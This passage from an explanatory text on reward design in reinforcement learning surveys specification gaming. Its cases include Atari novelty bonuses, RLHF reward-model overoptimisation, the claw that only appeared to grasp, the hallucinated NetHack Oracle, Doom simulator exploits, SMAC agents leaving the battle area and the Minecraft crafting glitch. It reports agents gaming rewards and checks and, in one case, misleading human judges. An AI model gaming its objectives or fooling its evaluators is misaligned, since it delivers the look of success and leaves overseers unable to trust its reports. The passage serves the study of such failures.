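The numbers have no meaning in themselves, but they are useful because a network makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data. The error is therefore high in unfamiliar places and falls as the agent returns to them.

The table gives average final scores on six Atari games with very sparse rewards.

| Game | Game score only | Score plus RND bonus | Average human |
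|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the rest. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded only with the bonus, and not with points, still found more than half of the rooms. It also picked up keys and scored points, because new rooms lie behind locked doors.

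The agent did less well at planning ahead. The first level has six doors and four keys, and any key opens any door but works only once. To get through the last two doors, a player has to leave two easier ones shut. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the novelty of what lies beyond the last two was not enough to outweigh those points, so the agent saved its keys only rarely and by accident.

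Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue across deaths, since an agent that loses all future novelty when it dies may become too cautious to try a difficult jump. They did not do this for game points, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat the process forever, much as the Road Runner agent did.

Once the trained agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the novelty bonus high. If so, the agent was earning the bonus by repeating dangerous moves, without discovering anything.

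### The noisy TV and the Pokémon agent

Many earlier bonuses rewarded an agent for failing to predict what it would see next. This works while errors come from inexperience, but some events stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. The standard thought experiment, known as the noisy TV problem, is a television showing static. The agent can't predict the next frame, so it earns the most reward by staying in front of the television.

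RND avoids one cause of the noisy-television problem, because $f(x)$ depends only on the current screen and involves no chance. To see how much this mattered, Burda and colleagues kept the rest of their method but rewarded errors in predicting features of the next screen instead. In Montezuma's Revenge the average score fell to 400, lower than with no bonus, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The test sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent at a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next, and this earned it reward just as the television's randomness would.

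Peter Whidden ran into a related problem while training an agent to play Pokémon Red, as he recounts in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step it compared the current screen with the stored ones, and if none was a close match, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. At first this worked, and the agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. These moving parts kept combining into screens that had no close match, so the agent could earn rewards much more easily there than by walking to the next town.

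This differs somewhat from the noisy TV of the thought experiment because Whidden's bonus did not involve prediction. The flowers could have moved in a regular cycle and still produced many new combinations with everything else on the screen. The problem was that the bonus treated a different picture as a different situation. Whidden fixed it by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that detected only the presence of flowers would not have had this problem, but might find endless variety in something else it did detect.

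Later work on the same game had trouble with other rewards. Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, trained an agent that beat the first gym leader and reached Cerulean City, several hours into the game (*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *PokeRL* (2026) reports that in their experiments, badly tuned bonuses made agents grind or skip events the game requires.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

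A novelty bonus helps an agent find a reward but contains no information about what the designers want. People can recognise success at some tasks, such as a backflip, without being able to write a rule for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned such judgements into a reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

Asking a person to score every step would take thousands of hours. Instead, they trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgements, and used its output $\hat r$ as the reward. Three processes run at the same time:

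1. The agent plays, and a standard algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this play, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, and its updated predictions go back to the agent.

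To learn from choices, the model needs a rule connecting rewards to preferences. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is taken to be

$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observes and does at each step of a clip. If the predicted rewards of clip 1 add up to 1 more than those of clip 2, the model expects a person to choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. For a difference of 3 it expects 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless answer would not distort the rewards too much.

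Contractors made about 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison. This took roughly five hours per game and covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The agent never saw the game score, which the researchers used to measure results and to generate artificial comparisons that always favoured the higher-scoring clip.

Agents trained on 3,300 artificial comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the game score in Beam Rider and Pong. They learned more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but never caught up. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to finish the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on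 human comparisons did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm. Agents using that algorithm rarely overtook a car by chance, but people preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, which amounted to a shaping reward. Each human result comes from a single run.

The method also worked where no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

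### The claw and the frozen reward model

In one of the project's robot tasks, a person judged single-camera clips of a claw trying to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it "only appeared to be grasping ...", as the OpenAI blog post quoted by Dharna and colleagues puts it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

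Here the reward model may have learned people's choices perfectly well, but those choices were about how a grasp looked from one angle, and the designers wanted an actual grasp. Dharna and colleagues describe the agent as shaping what the person sees in order to deceive, but a simpler explanation fits the account just as well: hovering in front of the object is easier than gripping it, people preferred clips where the agent hovered, and training reinforced it. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have represented the person at all.

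Reward models can also fail when the judgements are correct. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and its rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part.

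In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied this more closely on nine games. They gave their agents recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them artificial. The agents beat plain imitation of the expert in seven games. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

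Training a new agent on a finished reward model was not significantly better in any game than training with a model that was still learning, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on in these three games, the predicted reward climbed steeply while the true score collapsed. Human error can't explain the result, because the artificial comparisons came from the game's own score. The new agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued, and because the model was frozen, no new comparison could correct it.

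When comparisons continued during training, reward hacking sometimes began, but only temporarily. Once the exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, annotators preferred the alternatives, and the exploit stopped earning reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. This is good evidence for continued feedback in games where the annotator can recognise a bad clip. Continued feedback would not have helped with the claw, because people preferred the clips that showed the exploit.

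Comparisons also leave out the size of a difference. Preferring a clip worth 11 points to one worth 10 is recorded in the same way as preferring a clip worth 100 points to one worth 10. This was one reason agents in Seaquest, a submarine game, kept shooting enemies and never learned to surface with the divers they had rescued.

Human annotators brought their own ideas of good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball go and taking an easy hit after the restart. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, but this trapped it in repetitive movements. These annotators were in effect adding shaping rewards by hand, with the same risks as when designers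 write them into code.

### How far to optimise a reward model

Developers of language models later used the same method to train assistants, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements for precise measurements would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked them against the gold score.

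They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with a quantity called the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

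$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

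Optimisation should stop at the peak of each curve, which is $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. At twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$, and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning, the answers are no better than the original model's, and beyond that they are worse.

The proxy's score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. Finding the gold score's peak requires an independent measure of quality, such as new human judgements. Gao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, a penalty on the reward for moving away from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from that model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

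Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score, as opposed to a levelling off, mainly to answers unlike any the proxy trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length when the extra text has become useless. Independent random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus such noise, selecting answers with high proxy scores would favour both quality and lucky noise. About half of each gain in the proxy would be real if the two varied equally, and under standard assumptions about the noise, more optimisation would never lower the gold score.

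Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Replacing the proxy during training should help too. If developers divide the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new proxy for each, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d \log k$, provided the constants don't change between rounds. This agrees with Ibarz and colleagues' results in Atari.

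*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It is less clear how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount but did not find an explicit law.

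Another limit is that the gold model is correct by definition, so the experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the judgements it was trained on, but not any gap between those judgements and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the grasping robot as an example of what their set-up does not capture.

### Motif and the hallucinated Oracle

A language model can judge instead of a person. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied this to NetHack, where agents trained on the score had stayed on the early levels. The game often prints a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, Meta's language model, and asked which was the better sign. They trained a reward model on its choices, using the same preference formula as before. To discourage repetition, they reduced the reward each time a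 message reappeared in the same game.

An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also survived longer and killed more monsters, while the score-trained agent rushed downstairs into dangers it couldn't handle. Training on both rewards gave the highest score.

The hardest test was to find the Oracle, a character more than five levels down. The environment gives a reward of 50 for reaching her and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations, but an agent trained on this reward plus Motif's succeeded in about 30% of games. The researchers watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level.

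The agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould and ate the corpse. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures from the game. The agent then approached a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster would come to look like the Oracle. The program that tests for success checks whether a character near the agent looks like the Oracle, so it recorded the task as complete.

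The fault was in that check, which tested for an appearance that usually goes with having found the Oracle. The agent produced that appearance without travelling to the Oracle. Motif's reward contributed by teaching the agent to fight and stay alive, though it did not reward hallucinating an Oracle. Without those skills, the agent would hardly ever have reached the loophole. Agents trained on the Oracle reward alone never found the loophole.

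Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to bad behaviour together. The name slightly understates the problem with the Oracle reward, which already had a flaw that the combination exposed. Agents trained on it alone behaved acceptably only in the sense that they achieved nothing, and a more capable agent might have found the mould without Motif. As with the racing car that needs ten correct moves in a row, a serious error in a sparse reward can stay hidden until something helps the agent to reach it.

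Two follow-up tests support this reading. When the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif succeeded less often but still did well. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Both routes earned the same 50 points, so small differences in the bonus could determine which one the agent found. A designer could hardly have predicted this from the two sets of instructions.

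### A Doom agent inside its own simulator

Designers can also replace the game with a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The reward is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a network on 10,000 recorded games of random Doom play to predict, from the agent's actions so far, what the next frame would contain and whether the agent would die. This "world model" could then simulate the game by itself, and a small controller trained entirely inside the simulation before playing real Doom.

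In early experiments the controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. If a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish, which does not happen in real Doom. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, like a player with access to the game engine's memory, and this made the model's weaknesses easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulation less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how random each predicted frame is. The table shows average survival times for controllers trained at different temperatures.

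| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulation | Steps survived in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, they needed no exploit to survive because the simulated monsters failed to shoot. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made exploits unreliable, and at 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the simulation. At higher temperatures, the simulation became too hard to learn from. Finding the best setting required testing in real Doom.

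The reward was correct, since surviving is the whole task, but the simulated environment was flawed. With the claw, the physics was sound and the human judgement was wrong. The cause here resembles that of the frozen reward models, because a network had learned from a limited set of experiences and optimisation pushed the agent into situations where the network's predictions were wrong.

For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly returning to the real environment, recording what the improved agent does there and retraining the world model on those recordings. They also suggest rewarding the agent, while it is in the real game, for reaching places where the world model predicts badly. This novelty bonus, based on prediction error, would lead the agent to collect data where the model is least accurate. It would also reintroduce the noisy TV problem, because some of those places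 are unpredictable however much data the agent collects.

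## 2018–2022: added rewards in Dota, StarCraft and other large games

The video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II have a clear winner, as Go does, but an agent learns far less from each result. In Dota 2, OpenAI's agents each made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, over a hundred times the number of moves in a game of Go. They also saw only part of the map and played in teams of five. OpenAI added rewards for intermediate events such as collecting gold. DeepMind kept the win-or-loss reward for StarCraft II but also trained its agents to imitate human players. For the shooting game Quake III, it added rewards and used an evolutionary process to adjust them.

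### Why one result per game was not enough

AlphaGo Zero also got a single reward per game, but its tree search produced a training target for every move. Looking ahead is much harder in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, because part of the map is hidden and there are far more possible actions. A Dota 2 hero has 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step, and a StarCraft II player has about $10^{26}$. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents and DeepMind's StarCraft II agents played without tree search.

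Hidden information also adds luck to the result. A sensible attack can fail because of enemies the agent could not see, and training then makes that attack less likely. A reward based only on the result is also the same for every hero on a team, even if four play well and the fifth loses the game.

### OpenAI Five's reward

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, whose developers wanted the policy most likely to beat professional Dota 2 players. They trained it on a longer list of rewards, which they wrote at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and later changed only slightly.

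Each player in Dota 2 controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes between the two bases. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. The table lists some of the rewards.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
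| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | The hero who recovers |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero in that lane |

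Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty that only partly offsets the reward for the kill, because the killer gains a lot of gold and experience, which other rows already reward. The reward for health is nonlinear, so losing the first half of a full health bar lowers a hero's reward by about 0.56 and losing the second half lowers it by about 1.44.

Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. The health reward comes close to the required form, since a hero who is wounded and then heals loses and regains roughly the same reward. The gold reward does not, because a hero keeps the reward after spending the gold. A hero could therefore, in principle, raise its return by collecting gold that didn't help the team win.

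The system limits this by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. The rewards of all ten heroes then add up to zero, and anything both teams gain equally cancels out. Otherwise, in self-play, where the same policy usually controls both teams, both copies could earn more by avoiding each other and collecting gold for as long as possible.

A second adjustment accounts for heroes growing stronger during a game. A hero who struggles to kill one creep at the start may later kill several with one blow, so late play produces much larger rewards and would otherwise dominate training. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the time in minutes. After 45 minutes this factor is about 0.1, so destroying a barracks earns each hero 0.6, while winning still earns 5.

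### Team spirit and the discount horizon

The table gives some rewards to individual heroes, which helps each hero learn which of its own actions worked but also encourages selfish play. OpenAI controlled this with a parameter called team spirit, written $\tau$. If a hero's own reward is $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

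Suppose one hero earns 100 gold, worth a reward of 0.6, and its teammates earn nothing. With $\tau = 0.3$, the hero receives 0.456 and each teammate receives 0.036. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.12. The total is 0.6 in both cases, but at $\tau = 1$ a hero has no reason to compete with its teammates for gold.

Berner and colleagues wanted to end training with $\tau = 1$, since a team wins or loses together. In small experiments, fully selfish heroes learned fastest at first, but those trained with $\tau = 0.3$ or $0.5$ soon overtook them. The main training run therefore raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1.

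OpenAI also changed the discount factor during training. It described discounting by a horizon $H$, measured in game time:

$$H = \frac{0.133 \text{ seconds}}{1-\gamma}$$

The agents make a decision every 0.133 seconds, and a reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its value. The horizon increased from one minute to 14 during training. Near the start of a game, with a three-minute horizon, a win ten minutes away is worth only about 0.18 to a hero, the same as collecting 30 gold immediately. With a 14-minute horizon, it is worth about 2.4, or roughly 400 gold. The agents therefore learned almost entirely from the added rewards early in training, and winning gained influence later.

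In a separate test, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer horizons, up to 12 minutes. The agents with longer horizons won more often against the original, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

### Dota 2 on wins alone

In another small experiment, the team rewarded the agent only for the result of the game and set the horizon to an hour. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently. On OpenAI's rating scale, random play scores 0, the bot scores about 100, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

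The agent rewarded only for winning needed much more play to learn than one with the full reward. It was weak in the opening but coordinated its fights well near the end, as one would expect when the only reward comes at the end. So the added rewards were not strictly necessary for learning to play Dota 2 competently. OpenAI didn't run the experiment at full scale, so it is unknown whether wins alone could have produced a champion. Even with the added rewards, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game in about ten months, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

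In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. Both teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI Five bought items according to hand-written rules.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues also left out discounting, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games" (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

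With this reward, an agent may never learn a better strategy that gets worse results at first. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first tries them, and lose. Training then discourages it from using aircraft long before it could become good with them.

DeepMind's solution was to first train a network to predict the actions in 971,000 human games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. It then trained that network further with reinforcement learning, using a penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from human play.

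AlphaStar could also earn rewards for following a plan taken from a randomly chosen human game. The plan included the build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and AlphaStar earned more reward the closer its own construction came to the plan. A reward like this is a poor proxy for winning, since no build order is right against every opponent. But the policy also received the plan as an input, so it learned to follow a plan when it had one and was free to choose its own strategy when it didn't. It had no plan in the tests against people.

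Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human games contributed, in a simplified set-up with one map and one match-up. They used Elo, a rating system from chess, with a bot that does nothing scoring 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot scoring 418.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
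| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human plans | 1,540 |

An agent trained on wins without human games was therefore weaker than the very easy bot. Starting from imitation made the agent much stronger, but further training on wins added only 84 points unless the training also kept the policy close to human play. The penalty for departing from human play probably helped by keeping strategies such as aircraft in use long enough for the agent to improve at them.

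The other addition was a league of opponents. In StarCraft II, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A, so an agent that plays only its latest copy can cycle through strategies without improving overall. DeepMind's main agents also played earlier versions of agents from across the league, and more often faced those they had trouble beating. An agent that beats an opponent with probability $x$ faces it with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$. With $p=2$, it plays an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten.

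The league also contained exploiters, agents meant to give the main agents losses to learn from. Some trained only to beat the current main agents, and others trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Exploiters got the usual reward for winning, so the league changed the opponents but not the reward. In the simplified set-up, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

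AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. It played under anonymous accounts, and its opponents did not get to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it. That is a serious gap in the evidence, given that the Go program KataGo lost to the ring attack.

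### Evolving the reward in Quake III

In the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III, two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues found that an agent trained only on the result learned nothing (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). One likely reason is that beginners hardly ever capture a flag. Most of their matches would end 0–0, and the researchers broke ties at random, so the results contain almost no information about who played better. In Dota 2, by contrast, creeps attack the enemy base even when players control their heroes badly.

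Quake III also awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each DeepMind agent converted the points $\rho_t$ into a reward through its own rule $\mathbf{w}$, which could make some events count for more than others. A population of 30 agents then trained at two levels:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

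Reinforcement learning changed each agent's policy to increase $J_{\text{inner}}$, while an evolutionary process changed $\mathbf{w}$ to increase $J_{\text{outer}}$ by replacing weak agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. A $\mathbf{w}$ that taught agents to collect points without winning would tend to disappear, because those agents would lose and be replaced.

The resulting agents won more often than strong human players, on maps that neither had seen. Agents with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving at a lower level of play. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, because the full system also had a more elaborate network and trained in a population instead of by ordinary self-play. Two professional games testers then spent twelve hours looking for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents and won only 25% of games.

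### Checking the added rewards against wins

In each of these games, designers could test an added reward by seeing whether it produced more wins. Jaderberg and colleagues automated that test. OpenAI tested its added rewards by rating new versions of its agent solely on the results of games against 83 reference agents.

At one stage OpenAI's Dota heroes learned to move as a group of five along a single lane and fight anyone they met. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the gold and experience available in the other lanes. The team then assigned heroes to lanes and added a penalty of 0.15 per second for leaving them. A later experiment found little benefit from training with the lane assignments rather than without them, so the penalty may have been unnecessary. The team could not have learned this from the added reward alone, because the penalty was part of it.

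An accident showed more directly that the shaped reward and winning could diverge. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of games against the unaltered one. Its shaped reward was about the same as before, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

OpenAI could sometimes change the game instead of the reward. Early in training, heroes always lost to a powerful monster called Roshan, so they learned to avoid it and kept doing so even after they became strong enough to win. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in training games, so that heroes sometimes found it easy to kill and could learn that it was worth fighting.

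The strength of a high win rate as evidence depends on the opponents, so OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although that figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

### Shields that grow back

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles that researchers use to study cooperation. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reward as the damage done to enemies, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning.

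Some enemies have shields that recover over time. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, of agents that could have killed such enemies but let their shields recover, then damaged them again. Each point of damage earns a reward of 1, so removing 200 points of regrown shield is worth as much as winning the battle.

The designers patched this exploit, according to Dharna and colleagues, but regeneration continued to affect the reward. SMAC rescales rewards so that the total for a battle should be at most 20, but *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter alternative, warns that the total can exceed this because health and shields regenerate. One remedy would be to subtract a point of reward for every point an enemy recovers. OpenAI Five already used a similar method. A hero gained reward when an enemy lost health and lost about as much when the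 enemy healed, so wounding the same enemy repeatedly earned little or no net reward.

### Winning by leaving the game

Removing the added rewards from SMAC exposed a different fault. In another account collected by Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster recalls early experiments in which the agents' rewards rose steadily and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them.

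The reward for winning was correct here, and the agents' side did win. But the researchers wanted the agents to learn to fight, and the win rate didn't show who had done the fighting. They fixed the environment by changing what happened at the boundary, so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, walls and ramps, and the agents found several faults of this kind. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) stresses that neither team was rewarded directly for using the objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to use the objects to alter their surroundings. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb over obstacles and into the hiders' shelters. Competition between the teams kept creating new problems for them to solve, much as self-play had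 in Go.

In early versions the space had no edges, so hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, seekers climbed on top of a box and "surfed" on it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could carry the box with it. Hiders also learned to force a ramp through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use it, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

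Box surfing counts as finding the hiders, so designers could not have recognized it as a fault from the win rate. People had already played Dota 2 and StarCraft II competitively for years, which gave them strong reasons to find and report bugs. A new environment has had no such testing, so its designers have to watch the agents as well as count their wins.

### Farming score in NetHack

The organisers of the 2021 NetHack competition ranked entries by the true objective, the number of games won, and used the median score to break ties (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No entry won a game, so the median score determined the ranking.

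Better players usually score higher. Winning human games average 6.98 million points, though a player can win with as few as 12,200, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. The best entry had a median score of 5,300, only a little above what players consider a beginner's score.

Using the median also affected how the entries played. The competition assigned characters of varying strength, and an exceptional game with a strong character raised the median no more than a fairly good one. Entries therefore gained more by improving their weak characters' results, and some did so by keeping to the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Many of their characters starved, probably because they had stopped exploring and ran out of food.

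Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to camp on the early levels. The three best entries overall, however, were hand-written programs, and Hambro and colleagues call the programs' restriction to the top levels intentional. In these cases the programmers optimised the proxy. This is closer to Goodhart's original economic setting than most examples from games, and removing reinforcement learning from the competition would not have prevented it.

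A later remedy was to report a second measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on NetHack's score, but also evaluates them on a measure of progress derived from games that people played. An agent that farms points on the first level can then get a high score but rate poorly on progress.

### Items that were never made

Minecraft has no final victory, so researchers have to choose a goal. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI set the agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The pickaxe requires a long chain of simpler items, and the agent earned rewards for obtaining each one. Like AlphaStar, the agent first learned by imitating people, using online videos of the game.

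The agent found that it could click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the game had filled in the ingredients. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent hadn't made it and couldn't use it. The reward program checked only whether the item was there, so it gave the agent the reward. Dharna and colleagues recount that the researchers suspected this was the main reason the agent failed to learn the later steps.

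In the published results, the agent trained from the general imitation model got as far as mining iron ore, which requires a working stone pickaxe, and making furnaces, but it never learned to smelt the iron. Dharna and colleagues also write that it didn't even learn what it needed for a basic pickaxe, which understates these results. The glitch may have held the agent back at particular items, but it can't have prevented all real crafting.

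The exploit did not appear when the researchers started from a version that had received extra training on the opening minutes of human games. That version made real tools from the start, so it could reach the larger rewards that depend on them. It obtained diamonds in almost 20% of games and the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. A false item earned a small immediate reward but gave no access to the larger ones, so the flaw in the reward did less harm once the agent knew a better route. The check was still wrong, and an agent with a different starting point could still exploit it.

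### Putting sportsmanship into the reward

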